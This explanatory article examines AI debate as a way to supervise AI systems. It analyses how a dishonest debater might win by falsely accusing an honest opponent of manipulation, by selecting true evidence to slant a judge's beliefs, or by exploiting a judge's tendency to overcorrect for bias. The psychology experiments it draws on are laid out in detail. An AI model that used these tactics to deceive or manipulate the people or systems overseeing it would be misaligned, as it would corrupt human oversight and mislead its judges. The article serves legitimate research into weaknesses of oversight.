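# False accusations of manipulation in AI debate and the judge who overcorrects

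## AI debate and the argument about false accusations

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one criticises the other's answer, and a judge decides which has won. The judge is a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a system trained to win debates would learn that telling the truth is the best way to win.

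The opponent is the main safeguard in this design. A debater might try to win by manipulation, which means swaying the judge with something other than the merits of the case, such as charm, fluency or framing. It can do this even if every statement it makes is true. The other debater has a strong incentive to point this out, since it wins if the judge agrees. But it has the same incentive when no manipulation has occurred. A dishonest debater facing defeat could accuse an honest opponent of manipulation, and the accusation might mislead even a careful judge. Research in psychology suggests that people who suspect they are biased correct for the bias they think they have, which may be larger than their actual bias or not exist at all.

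### Why training on wins might favour the truth

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names one winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each trains only to raise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, as Go and chess programs have done. The rules don't require either debater to defend a false answer, and both may give the same one. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign the roles. An honest debater argues for the true answer without manipulation, and a dishonest debater argues for the false one.

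Debate lets a judge rule on questions they could not have worked out alone. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person only has to weigh each point as it comes up, without having to think of it themselves.

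The mathematical version of debate replaces the human judge with a simple algorithm and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, and can answer only fairly easy questions unaided. If a single AI system gives it a solution to check, it can solve the larger class of problems known as NP. If two systems debate before it, it can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe is much larger still.

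One of their examples shows where debate gets its power. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If Alice's total is right and Bob says it is wrong, she can answer truthfully at every split and win when the judge tests the final number. A false accusation of error therefore loses, because the game reduces every dispute to a claim the judge can check.

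Real debates offer no such guarantee. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim, which they describe as empirical, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not. Every pixel was genuine,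 so the dishonest debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show, which makes the experiment relevant to manipulation as well as lying. But the debaters could not speak, so the honest one could respond to a misleading pixel only with another pixel and could not complain about its opponent's methods. The judge also had no beliefs about its own weaknesses that an accuser could exploit.

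### What exposure depends on

Irving and colleagues discuss two uses of exposure, which means telling the judge that the opponent is manipulating them. The first is against a "mind hack", a message that gets a person to do something dangerous merely by being read. They think one short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they would keep statements short. If one debater begins such an attack over several turns, the other can win by pointing it out. They also suggest telling the judge to punish a debater for misleading behaviour that the opponent reveals, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

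Both proposals extend the central claim from lies to manipulation. Exposing manipulation protects the judge only if detecting it and getting the judge to see it is easier than carrying it out. Making a false accusation (a claim that the opponent is manipulating the judge when it is not) must also be harder than answering one. A false accusation is a lie, so the central claim would cover it if the claim held without exception. But the prime-counting argument and the pixel experiment give little reason to think the claim holds for this lie. A checkable fact ends the dispute in the prime-counting game, and debaters could not make accusations in the pixel game.

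Because the judge is instructed to punish misleading behaviour, a debater with no good answer to the question can still win by persuading the judge that its opponent has been misleading.

### The exchange between Wei Dai and Michael Cohen

Commentators noticed the problem early. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a post on the researcher discussion site Alignment Forum, presented an early version of the paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). The paper describes an AI system that answers a human operator inside a sealed room and has no incentive to seek power outside it. Commenters on the post discussed adding a second system with the opposite reward, which would make the arrangement a debate.

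The questioner was almost certainly Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety. The post's list of comment prizes credits him with the thread that contains the exchange. The post's author wrote the replies, and his payment handle and references to the design as his own identify him as Michael K. Cohen, the paper's first author.

Dai observed that a debater about to lose has a strong incentive to claim that its opponent is attempting a mind hack and that the judge will be taken over unless it stops reading the opponent's messages. The judge could ask for an explanation, but the accuser could make one up. The judge also couldn't safely ask the opponent for a rebuttal, because the accuser says that reading the opponent's messages is dangerous. Dai added that AI debate as first proposed had the same problem.

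Cohen replied that, as he understood the central claim, mystifying a judge is harder than seeing through someone else's mystification, so the problem should not arise. He also proposed that if a debater ever tells the judge to stop reading the opponent, the judge should stop, and a random draw should give the accuser a 25% chance of winning.

Dai asked why the assumption, which he thought a big one, would prevent the false accusation at all. He also pointed out that under the rule, a debater that really is hacking the judge still wins 75% of the time when it is caught. Let *p* be the accuser's probability of winning under such a rule. A losing debater gains by making a false accusation whenever its chance of winning by argument is below *p*, so deterring false accusers requires a low *p*. A manipulator caught by its opponent still wins with probability 1 − *p*, so deterring manipulators requires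 a high *p*. No value of *p* can deter both, because the rule gives the accuser the same chance of winning whether the accusation is true or false.

Cohen then changed the demand so that the accuser would have to "use their words" and point out flaws in what the opponent is saying. The judge would punish the opponent only if the charge survived some back and forth. Dai pointed out that this assumes the judge is free of a large class of weaknesses. He compared them to a flaw in network software that lets an attacker in as soon as a message arrives. A counter-argument doesn't help if listening is what causes the harm. He could find no argument for the assumption in the debate paper and asked whether Cohen had one. Cohen had little to add, and wondered whether Paul Christiano, one of the debate paper's authors, had more confidence in the assumption.

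Dai's reading of the paper was close to right. Irving and colleagues give reasons for thinking that lies are easy to refute, and they state a belief about short sentences, but they do not argue that manipulation is easier to see through than to carry out. Cohen seems to have become less enthusiastic about the safeguard. He evidently also wrote *The "AI Debate" Debate*, a July 2020 post whose writer presents a box around the judge as his own work. In it, he allowed that an adversary may make the judge harder to trick, but he took little comfort from this if both debaters are pushing the judge in dangerous directions.

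Dai's scenario is extreme because it requires a judge whom a text can take over. A milder version, which involves only ordinary persuasion, is probably more relevant to existing systems. In that version, the judge can keep reading and hear the accused's full reply, but has no way to tell whether the reply, or the case before it, was persuasive for good reasons.

### Accusations of error and accusations of manipulation

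If a debater says that its opponent has misread a table, the judge can settle the matter by comparing the opponent's statement with the table. A debater that invents an error therefore risks being caught.

An accusation of manipulation concerns what happened in the judge's mind. For example, a debater might claim that its opponent's account is so smooth that it seems better supported than it is. To test this, the judge would have to know how convincing the same evidence would have been in clumsier words, but the judge has already read the smooth version. The accused debater cannot clear itself by showing that all its statements are true, because the accusation doesn't depend on any of them being false. The judge can check some accusations of manipulation. If a debater complains that a quotation was cut off halfway, the judge can read the other half. There is no comparable way to check complaints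 about tone, order or emphasis.

Judges cannot ignore such complaints, because a debater can manipulate them with true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this possibility formally. Their example is a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can win by establishing that the bridge is unsafe, while selecting evidence that also points towards neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody debated.

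The effect can be shown in a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports, step by step, the probability that the next bit of a long computation will be 1, and the other may challenge any report that looks wrong. Both estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules must tolerate small discrepancies. The first debater can therefore shift every report by a small amount Δ, upwards if some hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. This barely changes the debater's chance of winning if Δ is below a threshold that depends on how sensitive the computation is to any one step. But the information the judge receives about the hidden fact grows over *T* rounds at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it levels off.

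Holland and colleagues also propose a remedy, an accusation of slant that the judge can check. The opponent may challenge a series of reports for drifting in one direction, even if each is accurate enough to pass alone. In their model, a debater that reports without slant then wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, and one with a large enough persistent slant wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy works because the judge can draw fresh samples and compare them with the reports, but a person reading prose about a bridge has no independent record of how an unslanted debater would have chosen its evidence.

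The result is purely theoretical. It measures how much information the debate transmits about the hidden fact, not how far a real judge's beliefs move, and that information may well be correct. It does establish that a debater who is barred from making false statements can still shape what the judge learns. Exposing manipulation is therefore useful, but a false accusation of it is also hard to dismiss without consideration.

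### The argument in five premises

In an invented example, a hospital manager judges a debate about whether new scheduling software shortened waits in the hospital's emergency department. It did not. The honest debater shows that waits fell by 20 minutes after the software arrived, but that they fell by the same amount at a neighbouring hospital that never bought it, because the influenza season had ended. The manager is now about 80% sure that the software made no difference, and we assume that the evidence warrants exactly this confidence.

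The dishonest debater points out how tidy the story is, with one comparison, one cause and equal numbers, but disputes none of the figures. It says that people fall for tidy stories and that its opponent built this one to stop the manager from asking about anything else. The manager has heard that people trust simple explanations too readily and thinks she probably does too, so she discounts the comparison. Her confidence drops to 45%, and she rules for the software. The honest debater may protest that the story is tidy because the facts are, but even a well-argued protest hardly helps, because a manipulator would say the same thing.

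The manager has made a correction, which is a deliberate adjustment to remove an influence she believes is there. The correction was unwarranted because the comparison had not swayed her more than it deserved to. If the comparison's tidiness had added 5 points to her confidence, taking off 35 would have been an overcorrection, meaning a correction larger than the real bias, and would have left her biased in the opposite direction.

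1. Judges who receive a warning about bias correct by a lay theory of bias, that is, by their own belief about what sways their judgment, in which direction and by how much.
2. Such corrections can overshoot the real bias, or create a bias where there was none.
3. An accusation from a rival debater triggers these corrections as a warning from a neutral party does.
4. The honest debater cannot fully undo the effect by replying.
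5. A false accusation costs the accuser too little to deter it.

If all five hold, the power to expose manipulation does not by itself favour the truthful side.

The first two premises are claims about human psychology in general, and they could be true without mattering much to debate. The third applies them to debate, and a sceptic will probably challenge it most, since the judge knows that the accuser wants to win. A judge who discounts accusations for that reason would have kept the right answer about the hospital. But the same judge would also pay less attention when an honest debater exposes a real manipulation, and Irving and colleagues were counting on that exposure as a protection.

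The original game's win-or-lose scoring gives some support to the fifth premise. Irving and colleagues note that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind gains from risky moves, even ones that worsen its expected score, and that these could include lying or misleading. A losing debater therefore has reason to make an accusation that will probably fail. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award graded scores instead, so that risky moves that worsen the average result would be penalized, though this makes the judge's task harder.

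An honest debater can also accuse its opponent, and truthfully whenever the opponent is manipulating the judge, so the argument does not show that accusations favour liars overall. Which side gains depends on how much more readily judges act on true accusations than on false ones, and on how often each side has reason to make them.

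## How people correct for a suspected bias

The hospital manager lowered her confidence because of a belief about herself, without any evidence that the tidy comparison had swayed her. Premise 1 is that judges generally correct this way. Psychologists have studied such corrections since the 1980s, often by warning students that something irrelevant might have influenced their opinions and recording how those opinions change.

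### What a successful correction requires

*Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (Wilson and Brekke, 1994) defines mental contamination as unwanted judgments, emotions or behaviour that result from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. Whether a response is unwanted depends on the person's own standards. If a judge wants to decide on the merits but leans towards a debater partly because of its charm, her judgment is contaminated even if that debater is right.

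*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She wonders whether his race influenced her. She knows what her impression is but not how she formed it, so she cannot find out by examining it more closely.

Wilson and Brekke list four conditions for a successful correction. The person must be aware of the unwanted process, be motivated to correct for it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control over the response to adjust it.

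People are often unaware of a bias because they see only their finished judgment. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) adds that they are more likely to miss an influence when its source resembles the source of the thing they are judging. By this standard, the influence of a debater's framing is hard to notice, because the framing reaches the judge in the same sentences as the evidence.

People may not be motivated to correct for a bias because they find it threatening to learn that they are biased, and they often respond defensively (Vitriol and Moskowitz, 2021). They may also feel that the bias is justified. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) found an apparent example by accident in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*. They asked Ohio State University students to judge a proposal from a speaker who had worked at the University of Michigan, and told some of the students to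 set aside their feelings about him. Midway through the study, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team. Students who took part after the defeat reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings than earlier students had, and the instruction had no effect on their opinions.

A person who knows about a bias and wants to remove it may still lack the control to do so. *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) describes how trying to avoid a thought or action can make it more likely when a person is stressed, hurried or distracted. *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias* (Marks and Arkes, 2010) reports eight experiments in which people's success in disregarding information depended on whether they confused its source.

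Knowing the direction and size of the bias is probably the hardest condition to meet, because people cannot feel how far an influence has moved them. Professional training does not guarantee this knowledge. In *Forensic Clinicians' Understanding of Bias*, MacLean and Neal surveyed psychologists who assess people's mental health for legal cases. Some believed that made-up biases were real, and nearly all thought introspection was an effective remedy for bias, although earlier research had found that it is not.

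Warnings about bias have had mixed results. Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a biasing influence or drew attention to it. They report that the warning removed the bias in some studies, had no effect in others, and led people to adjust too little or too much in still others (quoted in Econlib, 2010). For example, people who have recently had the idea of kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But if they realise that the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than normal.

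People who are unaware of a bias, unmotivated to correct for it or unable to adjust their judgment usually correct too little or not at all. Those who suspect a bias and are willing and able to correct for it are more likely to overcorrect if they overestimate its size. A warning makes people aware of a possible bias and may motivate them to correct for it, but it rarely includes an estimate of the bias's size. It can therefore make corrections more common without making them more accurate. In AI debate, an accuser could give the judge an estimate, but it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

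### The flexible correction model

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed the flexible correction model in the 1990s to explain how people decide which way to adjust and by how much. Petty and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The person searches for possible biases, which requires both motivation and ability.
2. The person finds a candidate, such as the speaker's charm.
3. The person has a lay theory of the direction and size of the candidate's effect, or makes one up on the spot.
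4. The person adjusts the judgment by that theory, if willing and able to do so.

If any step fails, the person makes no correction. Someone who thinks hard about a question may therefore leave a bias in place because they never thought to look for one. In the hospital debate, the dishonest debater did this search for the manager and suggested a source of bias, the tidiness of the story. It also reminded her of the lay theory that people fall for tidy stories, and she estimated the size of the effect herself. She could complete all four steps even though the bias did not exist.

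Much of the evidence for the model comes from two papers by Wegener and Petty, published in 1993 and 1995. Vaughn and Weary (2003), in *Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments*, summarise the design. Participants thought about the weather in tropical vacation spots and judged the weather in places in the American Midwest. People tend to believe that thinking about the tropics makes Midwestern weather seem less desirable. When the researchers told participants to correct for the influence of the vacation spots, without telling them its direction, participants rated the Midwestern weather more favourably. According to Petty and colleagues, lay theories often predicted both the direction and the size of such corrections.

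The direction of the change matters because earlier accounts would not have predicted it. *The Flexible Correction Model* (Chien, Wegener and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers first thought of correction as subtraction, in which people take away whatever reactions they trace to the biasing factor. This theory suited experiments such as the one on kindness, where the bias was assimilation, a shift in judgment towards the context. Taking away the kind thoughts lowers the stranger's kindness rating, and taking away too many produces contrast, a shift away from the context. *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1997) builds on a model of this type by Leonard Martin and his colleagues, and proposes that assimilation occurs spontaneously.

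In the weather experiments, the initial bias was a contrast effect, in which the tropics made the Midwest look worse. A correction that always pushes a judgment away from its context would have made the Midwest look worse still. Participants instead moved their ratings towards the tropics, as their lay theory implied they should.

Another account, the inclusion/exclusion model, explains some of the same reversals without a lay theory of the bias's size. Bless and Schwarz (2010) argue that how people use a piece of information depends on whether they think an irrelevant influence brought it to mind, how representative it seems of the thing they are judging, and whether conversational norms make it appropriate to use. In this model, when people leave information out of their picture of a thing, that can itself produce contrast, for example because they use the information as a standard of comparison.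 An accusation could therefore distort a verdict even if the judge had no particular belief about how strongly tidy stories affect her.

The two accounts have different implications for a dishonest debater. If people correct according to their lay theories of bias, the debater can push the judge in whichever direction her theory allows. If she thinks she is too easily charmed, it could tell her that its opponent is charming, and if she thinks she is unfair to awkward speakers, it could point out its own awkwardness.

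In a study closer to debate, Wegener and three colleagues asked students how they thought noise would affect people's reactions to a message or speaker. Later in the session, they played the students a recording of a persuasive message with static that made it hard to hear, then told them all to correct for bias. Petty and colleagues report, from unpublished data, that the more strongly students believed noise makes people react negatively, the more favourably they rated the message and the speaker. This is what the model predicts, but there was no uninstructed group to show how far the instruction moved the ratings.

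Not everyone corrects after a mild warning. Vaughn and Weary had 195 students think about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica before rating the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines. About half first read a request to adjust for any unwanted influence they felt was present. Later in the session, the students reported how often they doubt their ability to understand why things happen. Among those who read the request, students with more of these doubts gave the Midwestern cities higher ratings, which indicates more correction. Among the others, the doubts made no difference. Premise 1 may therefore describe some judges better than others, and a judge with more such doubts would be an easier target for a false accusation.

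A blunter warning may affect more people. Stapel, Martin and Schwarz (1998), whose materials Vaughn and Weary adapted, reported that people corrected even for a subtle bias if researchers told them outright not to let the context influence them. That result deserves little weight on its own, because investigators later found that Diederik Stapel had fabricated data in other papers.

### The size of a correction and the verdict

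A simple formula shows how an error in the lay theory affects the verdict. Let *J* be the judge's final judgment, with positive values favouring the true answer and negative values the false one. Then

*J* = *m* + *b* − *c*

where *m* is the judgment that the merits warrant, *b* is the real bias and *c* is the bias the judge believes in and therefore subtracts. The final error, *J* − *m*, is *b* − *c*, the difference between the real bias and the believed one.

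A convenient scale for these quantities is log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of the false one. Zero means an even chance, and 1 means about 73% confidence in the true answer. The hospital manager's confidence fell from 80% (1.39) to 45% (−0.20). She had no bias to remove, so *b* was 0 and *c* was about 1.59.

The formula gives five possible outcomes. In each example below, the merits favour the true answer by *m* = 1.

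| Outcome | When it occurs | *b* | *c* | *J* | Confidence in the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection | *c* has the same sign as *b* but is smaller | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 79% |
| Exact correction | *c* equals *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Overcorrection | *c* has the same sign as *b* but is larger | 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Unwarranted correction | *b* is zero and *c* is not | 0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 45% |
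| Correction in the wrong direction | *c* and *b* have opposite signs | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 43% |

In the overcorrection example, the judge begins at 1.5, or 82%, and is slightly too confident in the right answer. She then subtracts more than three times the real bias and rules for the wrong side. In the last example, the real bias already favours the dishonest debater, but the judge thinks it favours the honest one, so her correction adds to the error. Petty and colleagues allow for all three of these harmful outcomes. They expect overcorrection especially when people overestimate the bias.

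A mistaken correction does not always change the verdict. If *c* were 0.8 in the example of overcorrection, *J* would be 0.7 and the judge would still choose the true answer. When the merits favour the true answer, the correction produces a wrong verdict only if *c* exceeds *m* + *b*, that is, if the judge overshoots the real bias by more than *m*. The judge would therefore have to make a large error to reject a strong case for the true answer, but a small error can change the verdict in a close debate.

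Corrections can also turn a wrong verdict into a right one. Suppose *m* is 1 and the dishonest debater's manipulation adds a bias of −1.5. The judge is then at −0.5 and about to rule for the false answer. If the honest debater exposes the manipulation and the judge estimates the bias at only −0.8, she ends at 0.3 and rules correctly, even though she has undercorrected.

### Reading more carefully and dismissing a cue

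In the formula, a warning affects only *c*, but an accusation could also make the judge reread the arguments or treat the opponent's style as irrelevant. Neither response requires her to estimate how much the style has influenced her, so neither is a correction in the sense of premise 1.

Careful reading brings the judgment closer to the merits if it helps the judge tell strong arguments from weak ones, but it may also leave a bias in place. Petty and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in a pleasant or neutral mood. Students in a pleasant mood liked the product more, whether or not the researchers had given them a reason to think hard about it. Those in a pleasant mood who thought hard had more favourable thoughts about the product, which made their attitudes more favourable.

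Petty and colleagues designed another experiment to separate correction from careful reading. They had 120 students read an interview in which a speaker either praised or insulted their university. The students then read a speech by the same speaker in favour of compulsory examinations for final-year students, with either strong or weak arguments. Afterwards, the researchers told half of the students not to let factors such as their opinion of the speaker influence their ratings.

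Without the instruction, students tended to favour the proposal more when the speaker was likable, though the difference fell short of statistical significance. With the instruction, the difference slightly reversed. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about the same amount in both groups. This gap should have grown if the instruction had made students think harder about the arguments, so they seem to have adjusted their opinions without re-examining the case. However, they received the instruction only after reading the speech, and an accusation halfway through a debate might affect how the judge reads the rest.

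The experiment supports the argument about false accusations less strongly than it might seem to. Most of the change came from students who had read the insulting interview. They became more favourable to the proposal when told to correct. Students with a likable speaker became somewhat less favourable, but that change was not statistically significant, and it is the kind of correction a debater needs from the judge when it accuses its opponent of charm. Petty and colleagues suggest that these students may have thought the likable speaker had little influence on them, perhaps because they disliked the proposal anyway. In that case, the result fits the model, and an accuser would first have to convince the judge that the charm had worked on her.

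A judge dismisses a cue when she treats it as a poor argument and gives it no weight. A student might decide that the speaker's friendliness has nothing to do with examinations and ignore it. She cannot overshoot, because she removes only the weight she had been giving the cue. If friendliness had been adding 0.5 to her judgment, dismissing it would remove at most 0.5. A student who corrects instead estimates how far friendliness has moved her and subtracts that estimate, which may be larger or smaller than the actual effect.

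Correcting for a suspected bias can reverse a cue's effect, which distinguishes it from simply thinking harder. Petty and colleagues wrote in 1998 that studies guided by the two main theories of persuasion had generally found that simple cues matter less when people think harder. None of those studies had reported a cue working in the opposite direction from usual. Petty and colleagues found such a reversal in another experiment, where they told students to correct for a bias that was not there.

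If the hospital manager had reread the comparison, she would have confirmed that waits fell by the same amount at both hospitals. If she had given no weight to the story's tidiness, she could still have relied on the comparison. The dishonest debater gained only because the manager lowered her confidence in the comparison itself, by an amount she could not check. A false accusation could even help the honest debater if it sends the judge back to the evidence.

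### When lay theories are accurate

People's theories about their own biases are sometimes right. Vaughn and Weary asked 29 students how being in their dream vacation spot would affect their judgment of an ordinary place, on a scale from −4 (less pleasant) to +4 (more pleasant). The average answer was −2.34, which matches the direction of the bias in earlier experiments. The students also knew that words seem rarer when they are harder to recall. In the main weather experiment, the students most prone to doubt did not overcorrect after the warning. Vaughn and Weary suggest that these students may have judged the bias remarkably well or simply adjusted cautiously.

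This evidence is consistent with premise 1, because a judge who corrects by an accurate lay theory is still correcting by a lay theory. But the more accurate the theory, the closer *c* comes to *b* and the less damage the correction does, so the objection applies mainly to premise 2, that corrections can overshoot or create a bias.

People who judge accurately how holidays and words bias them may not do the same for debates. They have often had the chance to notice that a grey city looks worse after a beach, but they rarely learn how much a well-written paragraph has swayed them. Baker (2019) notes in *The log in my eye* that researchers have seldom measured people's lay theories of political bias directly, and that people often underestimate their own biases. A judge who underestimates their own bias would tend to correct too little, which would limit the harm from false accusations but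 also weaken the effect of true ones.

A lay theory can also be accurate in general and wrong in a particular case. The manager may be right that tidy stories usually sway her, but she could still be wrong that the story about the two hospitals did. According to the Econlib post, economists would be more inclined than Wilson and Brekke to see a mix of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of human rationality. Errors in both directions could cancel out over many judgments. In AI debate, however, the opponent decides when to make an accusation, and a dishonest debater can save it for cases where the judge has no bias to correct.

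A judge who knew the usual size of a bias would still limit what the accuser can gain. Suppose that tidy stories typically add 0.5 to a judge's log odds, and that she subtracts exactly 0.5 whenever a debater accuses its opponent of telling one. If the accusation is false, she reaches the wrong verdict only when *m* is below 0.5, meaning she was less than about 62% confident in the true answer. The hospital manager, who began at 80%, would have dropped to about 71% and kept the right answer.

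## Correcting for a bias that is not there

Premise 2 is that corrections can overshoot the real bias or create a bias where none existed. The most direct test is a pair of experiments in which Petty and colleagues told students to set aside their feelings about a speaker. Other researchers have reminded people of an earlier influence or told mock jurors to ignore testimony they had already read.

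### Students who corrected after careful reading

In the first experiment, described earlier, this instruction removed the effect of the speaker's likability on students' support for his proposal for compulsory examinations. Petty and colleagues standardised the students' answers, so that one unit was roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Students who read strong arguments scored 0.58 higher than students who read weak ones. The instruction also raised support for the disliked speaker's proposal by 0.58, so students trying to be fair to him gave him as much extra support as he would have gained by replacing weak arguments with strong ones.

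The students did not make the same correction when they later rated the quality of the arguments. On an 11-point scale, they gave the liked speaker's arguments an average of 6.90 and the disliked speaker's 6.00, although the arguments were the same. The instruction did not significantly change these ratings. A judge in a debate might likewise adjust her verdict without changing her view of the arguments.

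The second experiment tested whether people would correct for a bias they did not have. Fifty-six students read the speech with strong arguments. Petty and colleagues encouraged half of them to read carefully by saying that the examinations might begin the following year and gave them only a one-digit number to remember. They told the other half that the examinations were ten years away and had them remember a seven-digit number while reading. Just before the students gave their opinions, half of each group read a request to judge the issue on its merits and not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

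Students rated the proposal on a scale from −16 to +16. Without the request to correct, distracted readers gave it 12.14 when they liked the speaker and 6.00 when they disliked him. Careful readers gave it 9.00 and 8.43, so his likability seemed to make almost no difference to them. If they had already corrected for likability, the request should have had little effect. But it had a similar effect on careful and distracted readers, and Petty and colleagues report that careful readers ended up more persuaded by the disliked speaker than by the liked one. This would be an unwarranted correction, like the hospital manager's.

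The table gives the average ratings in both experiments. The figures for the second combine careful and distracted readers.

| Experiment | Speaker | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (standardised scores) | Liked | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| First (standardised scores) | Disliked | −0.35 | 0.23 | +0.58 |
| Second (−16 to +16) | Liked | 10.57 | 9.29 | −1.28 |
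| Second (−16 to +16) | Disliked | 7.21 | 11.64 | +4.43 |

The second experiment gives weak support to premise 2 because it split 56 students across eight conditions, or about seven in each. The claim that careful readers had no bias depends on a gap of 0.57 points between two of these groups. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true gap between about 4 points in the disliked speaker's favour and about 5 in the liked speaker's. The reversal is also uncertain, because the disliked speaker's lead across all readers after the request was 2.35 points, which by the same calculation could easily arise by chance. The experiment does show that the request changed how likability affected opinions (*p* < 0.02). But if the careful readers had a bias that the experiment was too small to detect, some of their correction may have been warranted.

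The planned sample was also larger. Petty and colleagues separately analysed the students tested after the football defeat mentioned earlier, who did not correct. This was sensible because the speaker had worked for the winning university, but it means the published result comes from the part of the sample in which the correction appeared. Petty and colleagues suspect that the later students disliked the speaker so much that the careful readers among them argued against his speech as they read. A judge who has come to distrust a dishonest debater, and thinks her distrust is justified, may be just as unwilling to set that distrust aside.

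### Liked and disliked speakers

A false accusation against a persuasive honest debater calls for the judge to correct in the other direction, by lowering her opinion of the side she favours. Support for the liked speaker's proposal fell in both experiments, but neither drop was statistically significant.

The experiments were too small to rule out such a correction. In the first, each average in the table comes from about 30 students. If the instruction does lower support by 0.25, an experiment of that size would produce a significant result only about a fifth of the time. In the second, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4.5 points, as large as the rise for the disliked speaker, to a rise of about 2. The observed fall was modest, though. Students who liked the speaker still rated his proposal at 9.29 after the request, far above the neutral point of zero, and a judge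 who moved that little would have kept her verdict.

Students may also have had no favourable bias to remove. Petty and colleagues point out that the first experiment had no group that read the speech without knowing anything about the speaker. So they cannot tell whether the liked speaker had gained support, the disliked speaker had lost it, or both.

A similar imbalance appeared in an earlier experiment, in which nobody asked the participants to correct their judgments. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, tested 83 students in Germany. The students first listened to ten tones, marked each one as high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. Some students got four words that meant friendly or helpful, while the others got four that meant dishonourable. This is called priming, an attempt to influence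 a later judgment by bringing an idea to mind.

After a task with numbers, the students heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who gives his roommate some of the questions for an exam that the roommate has already failed once. This is both helpful and dishonest, so a listener could judge it either way. Before the story, half of the students had answered four questions about the tones and words, which reminded them of the first task without mentioning bias.

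Students who had no reminder judged Thomas in line with the words they had written down. On a nine-point likability scale, they gave him 6.10 after the positive words and 4.95 after the negative ones. Students who had the reminder did the reverse, giving him 5.60 after the positive words and 6.95 after the negative ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The reversal is good evidence of overcorrection. Suppose students would have given Thomas a 6 without seeing any of the words. A perfect correction would bring both groups back to 6, so if the group with negative words ends up above the group with positive words, at least one of them must have gone past 6. The experiment cannot show which group did, because every student saw one set of words or the other.

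The reminder raised ratings by 2.00 points after negative words and lowered them by only 0.50 after positive ones. Strack and colleagues note that Robert Wyer and his associates had found the same imbalance when they told people to disregard information about a person's behaviour. They cite the Wyer group's suggestion that we expect other people to be fairly decent. Favourable information then seems to add little to what we already assumed, so we think it has hardly influenced us. Unfavourable information seems to have influenced us a lot, so we think it needs a larger correction.

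This makes it harder to discredit an opponent by accusing it of charm, because the judge may believe the charm had little effect on her. The evidence suggests that a dishonest debater would do better to claim, falsely, that its opponent has unfairly turned the judge against it. A judge who believed this would correct in the accuser's favour, as the students did for the man who had insulted their university. Since only one debater can win, the honest one would lose whatever support the accuser gained.

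Strack and colleagues' experiment has weaknesses. They had not predicted the reversal, although earlier studies had found similar ones. When students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder only removed the effect of the primes and did not reverse it. Many psychologists also now doubt priming effects, because later researchers failed to reproduce several well-known ones. If the words in the listening task had no influence, the students who got the reminder corrected for a bias that was not there, which would support premise 2 even more directly. But if the priming effect in this experiment was due to chance, the reversal could be too, since it comes from groups of about 20.

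### Warnings that name no bias

The reminder pointed students to a specific source of influence. *The smell of bias* (Stapel, Martin and Schwarz, 1998) reports three studies, with 333 students, of warnings that don't name the source. Some students were warned that the context was biasing their judgment and asked to correct for it. Others received a conditional warning, which asked them to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them. The first group corrected in every condition, while the second corrected only when the source of the bias was easy to notice.

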